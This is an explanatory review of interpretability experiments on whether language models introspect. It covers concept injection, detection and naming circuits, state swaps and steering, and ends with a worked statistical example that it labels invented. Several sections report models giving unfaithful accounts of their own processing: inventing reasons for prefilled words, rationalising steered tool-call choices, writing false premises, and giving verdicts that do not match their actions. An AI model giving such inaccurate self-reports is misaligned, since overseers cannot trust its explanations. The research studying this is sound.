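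Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to those of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements and make up plausible ones. In one study, shoppers tended to choose the garment furthest to the right but said they chose it for the quality of the fabric. By this analogy, the model does detect the injection, but makes up its account of the content afterwards.

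The comparison is loose, because the shoppers knew what they had chosen and were wrong only about why. But Nisbett and Wilson also found that observers with no access to the participants' thoughts gave much the same explanations as the participants. A similar control would have Qwen complete "The thought is about" with no injection. If it usually wrote "apple", the injected model could make its wrong guesses without any information about its own state.

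### The order of the layers

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a change that affects detection more than naming. The researchers studied Gemma3-27B with transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of a model's MLPs. A transcoder breaks an MLP's output into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content, and two groups of these features matter for detection.

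The researchers call the first group evidence carriers. They are most concentrated at layer 38, just after the injection at layer 37, and become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each contributes very little. Some respond to content related to the injected concept, such as geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to more general features of text, such as interjections.

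The second group, which the researchers call gates, is in layers 45 to 61 and promotes the default answer "no". The gates are most active when there is no injection. The evidence carriers suppress them, which allows the model to answer "yes". When the researchers removed the carriers' contribution during an injection, the most important gate's activity roughly doubled.

To measure naming on its own, the researchers started Gemma's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish the sentence. Restoring the gates to their uninjected values, which cut detection by about three quarters, lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. In Qwen, by contrast, stopping the injection affected naming more than detection. A single weak signal would not easily explain both results, so together they are good evidence that detection and naming use partly separate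 machinery, though they come from different models.

These figures also show that naming does not depend on detection. Gemma named the right concept in 57.7% of runs when made to say it had detected something, but claimed a detection in only 39.5% when left to answer freely. So in at least about 18% of runs, it could complete the sentence correctly but would not have reported an injection. The injection was still active while Gemma completed the sentence, so the injection may have produced the word directly, as in Lindsey's example of a model made to say "love".

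Training strongly affects whether the model reports an injection. The gate pattern is much weaker in the version of Gemma not trained as an assistant, and that version reports detections about as often without an injection as with one. When an activation pattern associated with refusing requests was removed from the trained model, detection at an injection strength of 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and answers that also named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives rose from zero to 7.3%. The share of detections with a correct name stayed at about four in ten, so the removal mainly made the model more likely to report an injection, not better at identifying it.

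Naming an injection relies largely on different mechanisms from detecting it, and these are in later layers. Gemma detects injections best when they occur in the middle layers, but names them best when they occur in late layers, close to where the network produces the next word. Qwen shows a similar pattern, with detection highest for injections at layer 30 and correct naming highest for injections at layer 70.

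The layers that detect an injection come before the layers that name it, which matches the order of the model's answer. But layer order cannot explain a delay of many words. The model runs all its layers at every token, so the naming layers have already run by the time it writes "Yes". If layer order were the only obstacle, the name would be available by the end of that same token.

In Zou and colleagues' position task, the model must report both whether an injection occurred and where in a single token, so the text contains no delay between the two. They traced the answer to two groups of attention heads, the separate units that perform attention within each layer. Gate heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two router heads in a later layer influence which position it reports. Zou and colleagues copied the gate heads' output from a run with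 an injection at one position and the router heads' output from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3–5%.

The model thus detects an injection in earlier layers than it identifies a specific detail about it, though it does both before producing the first word. This order comes partly from the search, because Zou and colleagues looked for gate heads only in layers before the router heads. They did so because activations for position reports had begun to separate from those for "none" answers in earlier layers than those for the ten positions separated from each other.

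### Whether detection carries content

The circuit in Gemma complicates the claim that detection doesn't depend on content. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, so the signals that reach the gates depend on the concept. The gates turn those signals into a yes or no that contains no information about the concept. The model can therefore use concept-specific evidence to detect an injection without identifying what was injected.

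*Latent Introspection* tested whether information about the concept survives elsewhere. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues again injected the concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B built its cache for the first turn. They gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and a "no injection" option, and asked for the number of the injected concept. They shuffled the list between trials, so a push towards the concept's word would not by itself produce the right number. The list also prevented a default answer such as "apple".

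The measure was mutual information, which is how much the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. With nine equally likely concepts, the maximum is log₂(9), or 3.17 bits. Results across 24 prompts ranged from 0.52 to 1.66 bits. Even the best result is well below the maximum, which naming every concept correctly would require, and only slightly above the 1.58 bits needed to sort the concepts into three equal groups without error.

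These figures come from converting the state at layer 62 of 64 into probabilities for each number. The table covers the prompt that included the explanatory document about introspection, where the mutual information was 1.05 bits. It leaves out the "no injection" option.

| Concept | Probability when injected | Average over all nine injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
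| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The correct concept received about 30% of the probability on average, compared with 11% for random guessing. But "programming" and "truth" together received three quarters of the probability on average across all nine injections, so this model also has default guesses. The result for "love" is better evidence of specific information, because "love" was about eight times as likely when it was injected as it was on average.

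Lederman and Mahowald accept that the injection leaves information in the cache, but argue that the model may not recognise this information. A trace of "love" could make the model more likely to choose that word from the list, just as a recently heard word can influence someone's choice without their noticing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and also acknowledge that a general sense that something is unusual, combined with a lasting trace of the concept, could produce all their results.

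Prompts with higher mutual information about the concept also made the model more likely to say "yes" after an injection (r = 0.68), which suggests that detection and identification share a common capacity. But a prompt can make "yes" more likely without helping the model distinguish injected runs from uninjected ones. With the prompt that had the highest mutual information, detection was no better than chance. The correlation was not significant in two larger models.

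The 1.66 bits also measure information inside the network, not in the model's report. The amount of information drops in the last layers, so less of it reaches the number the model would write. Any that does reach the number would count as introspective access to content, because it must have come through the cache, but it would not show that the model recognised the concept as injected.

Failing to identify the source of a disturbance is a separate limitation. When a prompt pushes a model towards a concept, the model often mistakes this for an injection, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that a system could represent the content of its state without knowing how that state arose. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add that prompts also change internal states, so the mistake may reflect confusion about the source rather than a lack of access.

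A variation of the list experiment could help test whether the model recognises the injection or merely responds to its trace. The experimenter would inject a concept as before but ask the model to pick any number from the list, without mentioning injections. If the choices revealed just as much about the concept, the trace alone could explain the original result. If they revealed much less, the model would have to be using the information specifically to answer a question about its own state.

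## Testing a timing claim by changing a state at a chosen moment

An early signal can predict a later answer without contributing to it, for example when the wording of a question produces both by separate routes. The signal would come first in every run, but removing it would not change the answer. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the signal while keeping the text the same.

Kawada and Kellis (2026) found one signal that seems to be idle in this way, reported in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They gave models problems with proposed answers and recorded whether the models adopted them. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 equals 127, so a model can reject a proposed 138 by checking the last digit, but a proposed 137 passes that check. Probes distinguished proposals that pass such checks from those that fail, scoring 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 in Gemma-4-E4B, against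 about 0.47 for probes trained on shuffled labels. Pushing the activations along the corresponding direction raised Gemma's rate of adopting proposals from 37% to 53%, but had almost no effect on Llama, where the signal was easier to read.

For a fixed text, the effect of a state on a report is

effect = P(report | state changed) − P(report | state left alone)

The text is the same in both terms, so it cannot explain the difference. The experimenter also knows the layer and token where the change began, and can move that point to find out when the network uses the state.

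Kawada and Kellis did this on 108 problems. They replaced Llama's state at the proposed value with the state from a run that proposed a different value. This strongly affected the answer in early layers but had less effect in later ones, after other tokens had read the value. Replacing the state at the position where the model writes its answer had less effect in early layers and more in later ones. The two effects were equal at about layer 25 of 32, and at a similar relative depth in Qwen3-8B. This crossover shows when the information has moved to where it affects the answer, while an onset only shows when a probe can first read it. The crossover does not show that the model has committed to an answer, since replacing the state at the answer position flipped only 19% of answers.

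### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey used a timed intervention to test whether a model consults its earlier states when it judges its own output. Claude read a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and was asked what word came to mind. Lindsey then prefilled Claude's reply, writing a random word such as "bread" as if Claude had said it. When asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", Claude usually said it was an accident.

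Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations on the sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude became more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason why it had come to mind.

Lindsey measured this by the apology rate, the share of answers in which the model disowned the word. The test used 50 sentence-word pairs, five injection strengths and many layers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged each answer from its first 20 tokens. The table shows the conditions for Claude Opus 4.1.

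| Injection | What the condition tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal behaviour | Usually disowns the word |
| Matching concept, on the sentence | Use of an earlier state | Disowns it less often, at some layers |
| Random other concept, on the sentence | Whether any disturbance is enough | Smaller reduction than with the matching concept |
| Matching concept, on the later question | Whether the concept only has to be active | No similar reduction |

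Lindsey presents the rates as graphs and describes the reduction as significant within a range of layers. The reduction was largest slightly over halfway through the network. The layer two thirds of the way through, which worked best for detecting injections, showed no reduction. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. The smaller reductions are less certain because Lindsey took each model's best result across all layers and strengths, and because a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 50 pairs.

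The experiment tests the use of a past state because the injection ends before the prefilled word. As in *Latent Introspection*, the text is the same with or without the injection, so any influence on the answer must come through the key-value cache. The model's answer is false, because Lindsey chose the word and the model did not mean to say it, but influence through the cache still satisfies the definition of introspective access.

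This result also depends on the content of the injection. A model can say "yes, I detect an injected thought" for any concept, but here the injected concept has to match the prefilled word. A general sense that something is unusual can't explain why the match matters.

It is less clear what the model compares with the word. Lindsey describes two extremes. The model might work out again from the text what it would have said, or it might consult a stored prediction of its reply. If it worked only from the raw text, the injection could not have an effect. One possibility between these extremes is that the injection makes the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looks like a reasonable reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence under injection, but a model can do that and still misjudge what the sentence is about. A better check would be to ask the injected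 model how well "bread" fits the sentence. If that rating rose as much as its acceptance of the word, we would not need to suppose that it had consulted an intention.

A second rival account is that the stored trace of "bread" matches the word "bread" directly, without the model representing that it intended anything. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* warns of such shortcuts, which bypass the state that the report describes. Lindsey suggests a modest mechanism in which attention heads compare the word in the text with what the model had earlier predicted. The blog post *Introspection or entropy* accepts that such experiments show accurate and grounded reports in limited cases, but argues that introspection also requires the system to be aware of the state before it answers. The prefill experiment does not test for this earlier awareness.

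### Swapping in states from another prompt

A pattern added by an experimenter may put a model into a state it would never reach on its own. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, avoided this by using stored states from real prompts. They paired open requests, such as "Think of a food", with specific ones of the same length, such as "Describe haggis". Llama-3.1-70B gave an answer and then a verdict on whether someone had prefilled the start of that answer. Before the verdict, the researchers replaced the keys and values stored for the user's request with those from the paired request, leaving the answer and its activations unchanged.

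The swap changed the verdict in both directions. When the model had chosen its own food and the researchers swapped in the haggis request, it wrongly reported a prefill. This happened for all eight pairs of requests, though not at every moment the researchers tried the swap. When they had prefilled "Haggis is" after the open request, the model normally detected it. In the five pairs where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was 0.56 to 0.99 without the swap. After the swap, it was 0.16 in one pair and below 0.01 in the other four.

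The swap worked even when made as late as the start of the model's analysis of its own answer. This is better evidence of when the comparison happens than any recording could provide. The model can compare the answer with the stored request when someone asks, so it does not have to detect the prefill while reading it and store the result.

G. and Lindsey interpret the stored states as the model's intention to discuss a certain topic, but those states also contain the request. Anyone who read "Describe haggis" would suspect a prefill if the answer that followed was about pizza, but not if it began with "Haggis is". A text-only reader that saw the swapped-in request would therefore give the same verdicts as the model without knowing its intentions.

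Identical text produces identical stored states, so two natural states can differ only if the text differs. An experimenter who swaps in a natural state therefore risks swapping in information about the wording too. The alternative is to keep the wording the same and insert an artificial state, as Lindsey did. Because the two designs have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence that the verdict depends on stored states than either result alone. Neither design establishes that those states are intentions.

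### Steering along an early decision direction

Researchers who claim that models decide before they reason have also used interventions. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations just before the reasoning over runs that ended in a tool call, did the same for runs that did not, and took the difference:

v = μ(tool) − μ(no tool)

They then used a method called steering, adding a multiple of v to the model's activations to encourage a tool call or subtracting it to discourage one. They report that steering flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, though some of the weakest interventions flipped fewer. Each figure in the table comes from 100 examples not used to compute v.

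| Model and benchmark | Decision flipped | Weakest push | Strongest push | Strongest push, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Call to no call | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | No call to call | 16% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Call to no call | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | No call to call | 11% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Call to no call | 10% | 11% | – |
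| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | No call to call | 3% | 21% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Call to no call | 9% | 58% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | No call to call | 29% | 79% | – |

As a control, steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions. The tool-call direction therefore has a specific effect on what the model does.

The experiment is weaker evidence about when the model decides. The direction comes from activations before the reasoning, but Esakkiraja and colleagues applied it to the whole prompt and to every token the model wrote, including during the reasoning and the final choice. The flips show that the direction matters at some point in the run, but not necessarily before the reasoning.

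The last column suggests that much of the effect arises later. If steering simply reversed a decision the model had already made, it should work about as well with reasoning turned off. In Qwen3-4B, it worked less well without reasoning, and on When2Call it flipped fewer than half as many decisions.

When steering flipped a decision, the model's reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it could not play the song. With steering, it noted the same mismatch but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues regard this as rationalisation after the fact. They classified such cases using two other language models, which were told which response was steered and in which direction, and this may have biased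 the classifications.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, steered models along the direction of a probe that predicts the answer before the model writes its reasoning. This flipped over 50% of answers, significantly more than steering along orthogonal directions. When steering made the answer wrong, some models wrote true premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them, while others generated false premises that supported the wrong answer.

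An unsupported conclusion is the better evidence that the text did not produce the answer, because the stated premises support a different answer. Invented premises are ambiguous because the model may have reached its answer first and then generated premises to support it, or the steering may have produced the false premises, which then led to the answer. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could steer only at the last token before the reasoning and supply the reasoning from an unsteered run. If the answer still flipped, the change would have to come from the early state through an internal route.

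### Changing the next word without changing the answer

Han and colleagues made a much briefer intervention, at one layer of one token. They used puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B names several candidates as it reasons. Just before the model named one candidate, they replaced its layer 20 state with the one from just before it named a different candidate in the same run. The table gives the share of cases in which the model then named each of the two candidates.

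| Replacement state | Named the other candidate | Named the original candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.8% |
| From before the other candidate | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| From a random position in the run | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| From another mention of the original candidate | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Original state plus noise of matched size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The swap controlled the next name in most cases, and the controls show that this depended on which candidate the replacement state belonged to. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of swapped runs, compared with 0.3% of runs without a swap. This fits the probe results on the same puzzles, where probes of activations just before a name predicted that name far better than the final answer.

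Han and colleagues raise an objection to their own result. The state just before a name must contain what the later layers need to write that name, so swapping it should be expected to change the name. They also did not decide in advance how small a change in the final answer would count as no change. With 397 cases, the true rate of such changes could be as high as about 2%.

The stable final answer also does not show whether the model had settled on an answer before the swap. The model solves almost all of these puzzles, and after the swap it kept reasoning with its other stored states intact. It could have recovered a decision stored at other tokens, or worked out the answer later despite naming the wrong candidate first. The swap result therefore does not contradict the steering results, in which steering throughout the run flipped many answers.

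### A verdict that follows the answer

Kawada and Kellis then compared a model's handling of a proposed answer with its report about that answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 60 problems, each with a wrong proposed value, and it adopted the value in 28 of them. At the position where the model decides, they replaced its state in layers 19 to 30 with the state from a run that did not adopt the value.

They also split each state into two parts. The J-lens method finds directions associated with words the model could say, and they used a small set of these to reconstruct what they call the verbalisable part. The remainder is what the reconstruction leaves out. The table shows how many of the 60 values the model adopted after each swap, and how many it called correct when asked before and after it answered.

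| Part of the state swapped | Adopted | Called correct before answering | Called correct after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 58 | 29 |
| All of it | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Verbalisable part | 28 | 58 | 29 |
| Remainder | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Random part of the same dimension | 28 | 58 | 29 |

Swapping the full state reduced acceptance to zero. Swapping only the verbalisable part had no effect, although that part contained words such as "incorrectly" and "instead", which seem to describe a verdict. Swapping the rest of the state had the same effect as swapping all of it. In Qwen3-8B, swapping the full state had a smaller effect, and the non-verbalisable part accounted for 83% of it. Swapping the verbalisable part again had no effect.

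However, this division depends on the method. When Kawada and Kellis reconstructed Llama's states from a different set of interpretable features, the reconstructed part carried 75% of the effect, and the remainder also carried most of it. So what controls the answer can be described, even though it lies outside what the J-lens picks out.

Before answering, Llama called the value correct in 58 of 60 problems but then adopted fewer than half of those values, so its verdict was a poor guide to what it would do. That verdict stayed the same under every swap, but if the model gave it before the swapped position, the swap could not have affected it. After answering, the model called 29 values correct when there was no swap and none after the full swap, so the later verdict followed the altered decision.

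The later verdict accurately described what the model had just decided, and it depended on the internal state, since changing the state changed the verdict. Yet it could be pure self-inference, because by then the text contained both the proposed value and the model's own answer. A text-only reader that gave the verdict "correct" whenever the two numbers matched would have given it 28 times without a swap and never after the full swap. Llama's totals were 29 and 0.

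An intervention can thus make a report track a hidden state perfectly even when the state affects the report only through the model's output. Lindsey's prefill experiment avoids this by fixing the text before the question. Here, an experimenter could swap the state but supply the model's original answer. If the model still called the value correct, it would be relying on the written answer. If it called the value incorrect, the swapped state would have influenced the verdict internally.

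### How interventions mislead

Even a natural state can become unnatural when an experimenter moves it. In the puzzle experiment, a control state from a random position in the same run stopped the model from naming the original candidate in almost half of cases. Without that control, some of this disruption could be mistaken for evidence that the state contained a decision. With injected concepts, the risk is that the pattern for a word may also represent something else in the model, which Lindsey lists among the limits of the method.

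The strength of an intervention matters as much as its content, because weak injections often go unnoticed and strong ones can take over the answer. A strong injection of "vegetables" led Claude to say that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and we can't tell from that answer whether it detected an injection. In the prefill experiment, the judge had to classify every answer, including any nonsense, as a claim of intention or a disavowal. The random-concept control helps here because injecting an unrelated concept at the same strength should produce about as much nonsense.

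A strength that suits one model or task can also be far too weak for another. Esakkiraja and colleagues multiplied their direction by up to 12 in most settings but by up to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the activations were much larger. The right layer can vary by model and task too. When Kawada and Kellis applied the layers that worked in Llama to Qwen, the effect was the opposite of what they intended. If Lindsey had tested only the layer that was best for detecting injections, the prefill experiment would have seemed to show that Claude does not use its earlier states.

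An intervention that changes nothing is hard to interpret unless the same method is shown to work where it should have an effect. Han and colleagues tried steering before swapping. They pushed the activations at layer 20 along the direction that most increased their probe's preference for a chosen candidate. They first tested this at the point where the model writes its final answer, where an effective push should change the answer. It changed none of 400 answers. The software was altering the activations, because the same push elsewhere changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. Following a rule they had set in advance, they declared the steering experiment uninterpretable. The direction, strength or layer may have been wrong, and any of these errors would produce the same result as a model with no early decision to change.

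## A timing test worked through from design to verdict

Suppose an investigator wants to test whether a model detects injected concepts by an internal route. The experiment and results below are invented, but the controls come from published studies.

### The plan

The investigator chooses 200 concepts, writes a separate version of an opening message for each, and uses that version in every trial with that concept. The message tells the model that a researcher may inject a thought. After a fixed reply, the investigator asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" The model must begin its answer with "yes" or "no", and only that word counts as the report. The uninjected trials use the same 200 openings and serve the same purpose as the automatic trials in the slideshow experiment.

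To measure any general push towards "yes", the investigator follows the same openings with a second question that has a false premise, such as "Has the researcher given you a sense of smell?" A "no" flips more easily when "yes" was already almost as likely, so the investigator tries several such questions without an injection and keeps the one whose log-odds of "yes" are closest to those of the detection question.

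In one condition, the injection starts with the opening message and continues through the answer. In the other, it stops before the question, so it can affect the answer only through the key-value cache.

The injection layer and strength have to be chosen using concepts that are not in the main test. If an investigator tried 40 settings on the main data, none had a real effect, and the results were independent, there would be an 87% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which injected concepts into a model that also reads images, tried different layers on 50 selection concepts. The model's success rate on them ranged from zero at layer 21 to 38% at layer 37.

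Before collecting the main data, the investigator writes down four commitments:

1. With the injection removed before the question, the detection question will get more "yes" answers than the false question, and the 95% interval for the excess will lie above zero.
2. The same will hold while the injection continues.
3. Each condition stops at 200 trials, and the analysis happens once.
4. If a text-only reader can tell injected from uninjected trials before the first word of the answer, none of the results count.

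If the true rates after removal were 18% and 8%, 200 trials per question would confirm the first prediction about 85% of the time. The third commitment matters because checking after every 50 trials and stopping at the first significant result would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 13%.

### The counts

| "Yes" as the first word | Injection continues | Injection removed before the question | No injection |
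|---|---|---|---|
| Detection question | 60 of 200 | 36 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| False question | 24 of 200 | 16 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The usual standard error for a proportion p from n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). With no "yes" answers it is zero, which would make the false-alarm rate seem perfectly known. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against the formula for this reason. The investigator can instead ask which true rate would produce no false alarms in 200 trials only 5% of the time:

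(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.5%

The false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 1.5%, but it may not be zero. *Did I See It or Think It?* reported three false alarms in 972 trials, and a model with that rate would have more than a 50% chance of producing none in 200 trials.

While the injection continues, the detection question gets "yes" in 30% of trials and the false question in 12%, an excess of 18 points. If the two sets of trials are independent, the standard error of the excess is

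√(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/200) = 0.040

and the 95% interval is 18 ± 1.96 × 4.0, or about 10 to 26 points. After removal, the rates are 18% and 8%:

√(0.18 × 0.82/200 + 0.08 × 0.92/200) = 0.033

That gives an excess of 10 points, with an interval of about 3.5 to 16.5. Bowyer and colleagues found that such intervals are often too narrow in small samples, but the hybrid score interval, which is designed for smaller samples, gives nearly the same range here, 3.4 to 16.6.

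Both predictions hold after correction for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for every comparison an investigator has run, including those left out of the write-up. One of its methods, Holm's, requires the smaller of two p-values to be at most 2.5% and the larger at most 5%. Here they are below 0.001% and about 0.3%.

The excess fell from 18 to 10 points, but the interval for that 8-point drop runs from about −2 to 18. Because the interval includes zero, we can't conclude that removing the injection weakened the effect.

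### Pairing the trials

The two questions share their concepts and openings, so the trials are not independent. Some concepts may make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Comparing the two answers for each concept cancels that shared effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons whenever the same items appear on both sides of the comparison.

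The totals of 60 and 24 do not show how often the same concept got "yes" to both questions. Suppose it happened 18 times while the injection continued:

| | False question: "yes" | False question: "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection question: "yes" | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Detection question: "no" | 6 | 134 | 140 |
| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

Only the 42 and the 6 carry information about the difference, because the other concepts got the same answer to both questions. Calling these counts b and c, the standard error of the excess is

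√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(48 − 6.48) / 200 = 0.032

The excess is still 18 points, but the interval narrows to about 12 to 24. Pairing would have widened the interval slightly if no concept had got "yes" to both questions. Even in that worst case, the interval for the excess after removal would be about 3 to 17.

McNemar's test gives the matching p-value from z = (b − c)/√(b + c), which here is 36/√48, or 5.2. With few disagreements, the p-value can depend heavily on which version of the test is used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, reanalysed a medical study in which seven children changed in one direction and one in the other. The exact test, which tends to give p-values that are too large, gave p = 0.070, and the mid-p version, which partly corrects this, gave 0.039. They recommend mid-p because its error rate never exceeded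 the nominal level in the 9,595 scenarios they tried.

Repeating concepts causes the opposite problem. An investigator might use 50 concepts four times each and still count 200 trials. If answers for the same concept correlate at 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5

and the interval after removal becomes −0.3 to 20.3, which no longer excludes zero. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one real benchmark. *evalci* handles them by resampling whole groups instead of single answers.

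Neither correction covers the choice of false question. The intervals account for which concepts were sampled, but the test uses only one false question, and another might have got "yes" in 20% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald found large differences between their control questions under the same injection. A more cautious plan would include several false questions and compare the detection rate with the highest "yes" rate among them.

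The subtraction can also overcorrect. A model that detects something odd might mistake it for a new sense of smell, and its "yes" to the false question would then come partly from the ability under test.

### What the text gives away

The text-only reader guesses from the conversation so far whether the trial included an injection. Before the first word of the answer, the injected and uninjected trials for each concept have identical text. A reader that always makes the same guess for the same text is therefore right on exactly one trial in each pair, or 200 of 400. This 50% score follows from the design, so it needs no significance test.

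Once the reader can see the first word, it can use the model's own report. Guessing "injected" after "yes" and "uninjected" after "no" would be right in 60 + 200 of the 400 trials, or 65%, even if the remaining words leaked nothing. To measure leakage separately, the investigator takes the 140 injected answers that begin with "no" and 140 uninjected answers with the same openings. After seeing ten more words, the reader is right in 174 of these 280 answers, or 62%, with an interval of about 56% to 68%.

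The model wrote its first word before those ten words existed, so the 62% does not affect the main result. It does undermine timing arguments about later parts of the answer. If an answer begins with "no" and then reports a detection, the model may have based that report on its own odd wording. The same applies to a confidence rating at the end of the answer or a description of when the thought arrived. Such reports could still draw on an internal route, but their timing is not evidence that they do.

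To judge a claim about naming, the investigator needs a reader that tries to name the concept from the same words, because a reader can notice that a text is odd without being able to tell why.

### Testing many word positions

The investigator chose the tenth word in advance, so that comparison needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Searching for the word where leakage begins requires one, because testing 20 independent positions would give a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

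To correct for this with the maximum-statistic method, one of those Rousselet compares, the investigator swaps the labels "injected" and "uninjected" in a random selection of pairs, keeping each answer's words together, and records the reader's highest score at any position. After a few thousand repetitions, the score that only 5% of these maxima exceed becomes the threshold for every position. With 280 answers and 20 independent positions, the threshold would rise from about 55% to 58%, which is still below the 62% score. The real threshold would be somewhat lower, because the reader sees mostly the same text at neighbouring positions and so scores similarly on them.

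A popular alternative limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. It suits this purpose less well because strong leakage late in the answer makes false positives more likely at earlier words.

Even a corrected threshold does not show when the leakage starts. FieldTrip's *How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test*, a guide for users of a brain-recording toolbox, warns that the first detectable word still depends on the number of trials. If the reader scored 53% at the third word, the result would not be significant, but its interval would reach 59%, so the investigator could not rule out leakage there. Leakage can be ruled out at the first word because the text before it is identical, which is stronger evidence than a nonsignificant result at a later word.

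### The verdict

The results support a limited form of the claim. The model's first word depends on an earlier internal state through the cache, and a general push towards "yes", as measured by the false question, does not explain all of the effect. The excess after removal is about 10 trials in 100, and could be as low as 3 or 4. This is evidence that the model has introspective access on some trials, although it misses most injections.

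The word "concepts" in the claim needs more support. The investigator compared injections only with no injection, so the model may be responding to any disturbance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* proposes a control that uses random disturbances matched for how much they disrupt later processing. The counts also don't show that the model represents the oddity as a fact about itself, the step that *Can LLMs Introspect?* finds missing from tests of this kind.

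### Changing one result at a time

Suppose the model had also answered "yes" to the false question in 60 of 200 trials while the injection continued. The excess would be zero, with an interval of −9 to 9 points, and the 30% detection rate would no longer be evidence of detection. The absence of false alarms would not change this, because a bias towards "yes" caused by the injection would also be absent from trials without injection. The only evidence left for the claim would be the excess after the injection was removed. If that were also zero, the investigator could say only that injection makes "yes" more likely.

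Suppose instead that the effect disappears once the injection stops, with 16 "yes" answers to each question. There would still be an excess of 18 points during injection, and it would still not come from the text. But a continuing injection might directly make "yes" more likely for this particular question, without the model registering anything beforehand. The test would then show only that the current disturbance affects the answer, and would provide no evidence that the model can consult an earlier state.

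That would not prove that the model lacks such access, since the interval after removal would run from about −5 to 5 points. To call the effect negligible, the investigator has to set in advance the largest effect that would count as negligible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes equivalence tests that do this. Fitting the interval within 3 points of zero would take about 630 trials per question.

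*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports a null result of this stronger kind. Ferrara altered the internal processing of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 11,216 paired trials, the models' reports separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUC of about 0.5007, and an equivalence test put any advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. A model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs in the same test, so the method could detect the ability when present.

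Finally, suppose the reader scores above 50% before the answer begins. Either the paired texts differ somewhere, or they are identical and the reader is guessing correctly by chance. Perhaps the injected trials carry different trial numbers, or a script left the concept's name in the prompt. Under the fourth commitment, the investigator has to find the difference and rerun the experiment. Subtracting the reader's advantage from the model's would not repair the data, because the model may use the clue better or worse than the reader.

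### From observation to conclusion

| Observation | Strongest conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| "Yes" in 60 of 200 injected trials and 0 of 200 uninjected | Injection changes the first word of the answer |
| False question at 12% under the same injection | A general push towards "yes" explains part of the effect |
| Excess of 10 points with the injection removed before the question | On some trials, the report depends on an earlier internal state through the cache |
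| Reader at 50% before the first word | The first word does not rely on clues in the text |
| Reader at 62% ten words later | Later reports may rely on the text, so their timing is not evidence of access |
| False question also at 30% | Injection makes "yes" more likely, with no evidence of detection in that condition |
| No excess once the injection stops | A current disturbance affects the answer, with no evidence of access to an earlier state |
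| Reader above 50% before the first word | None until the investigator finds the cause and reruns the test |
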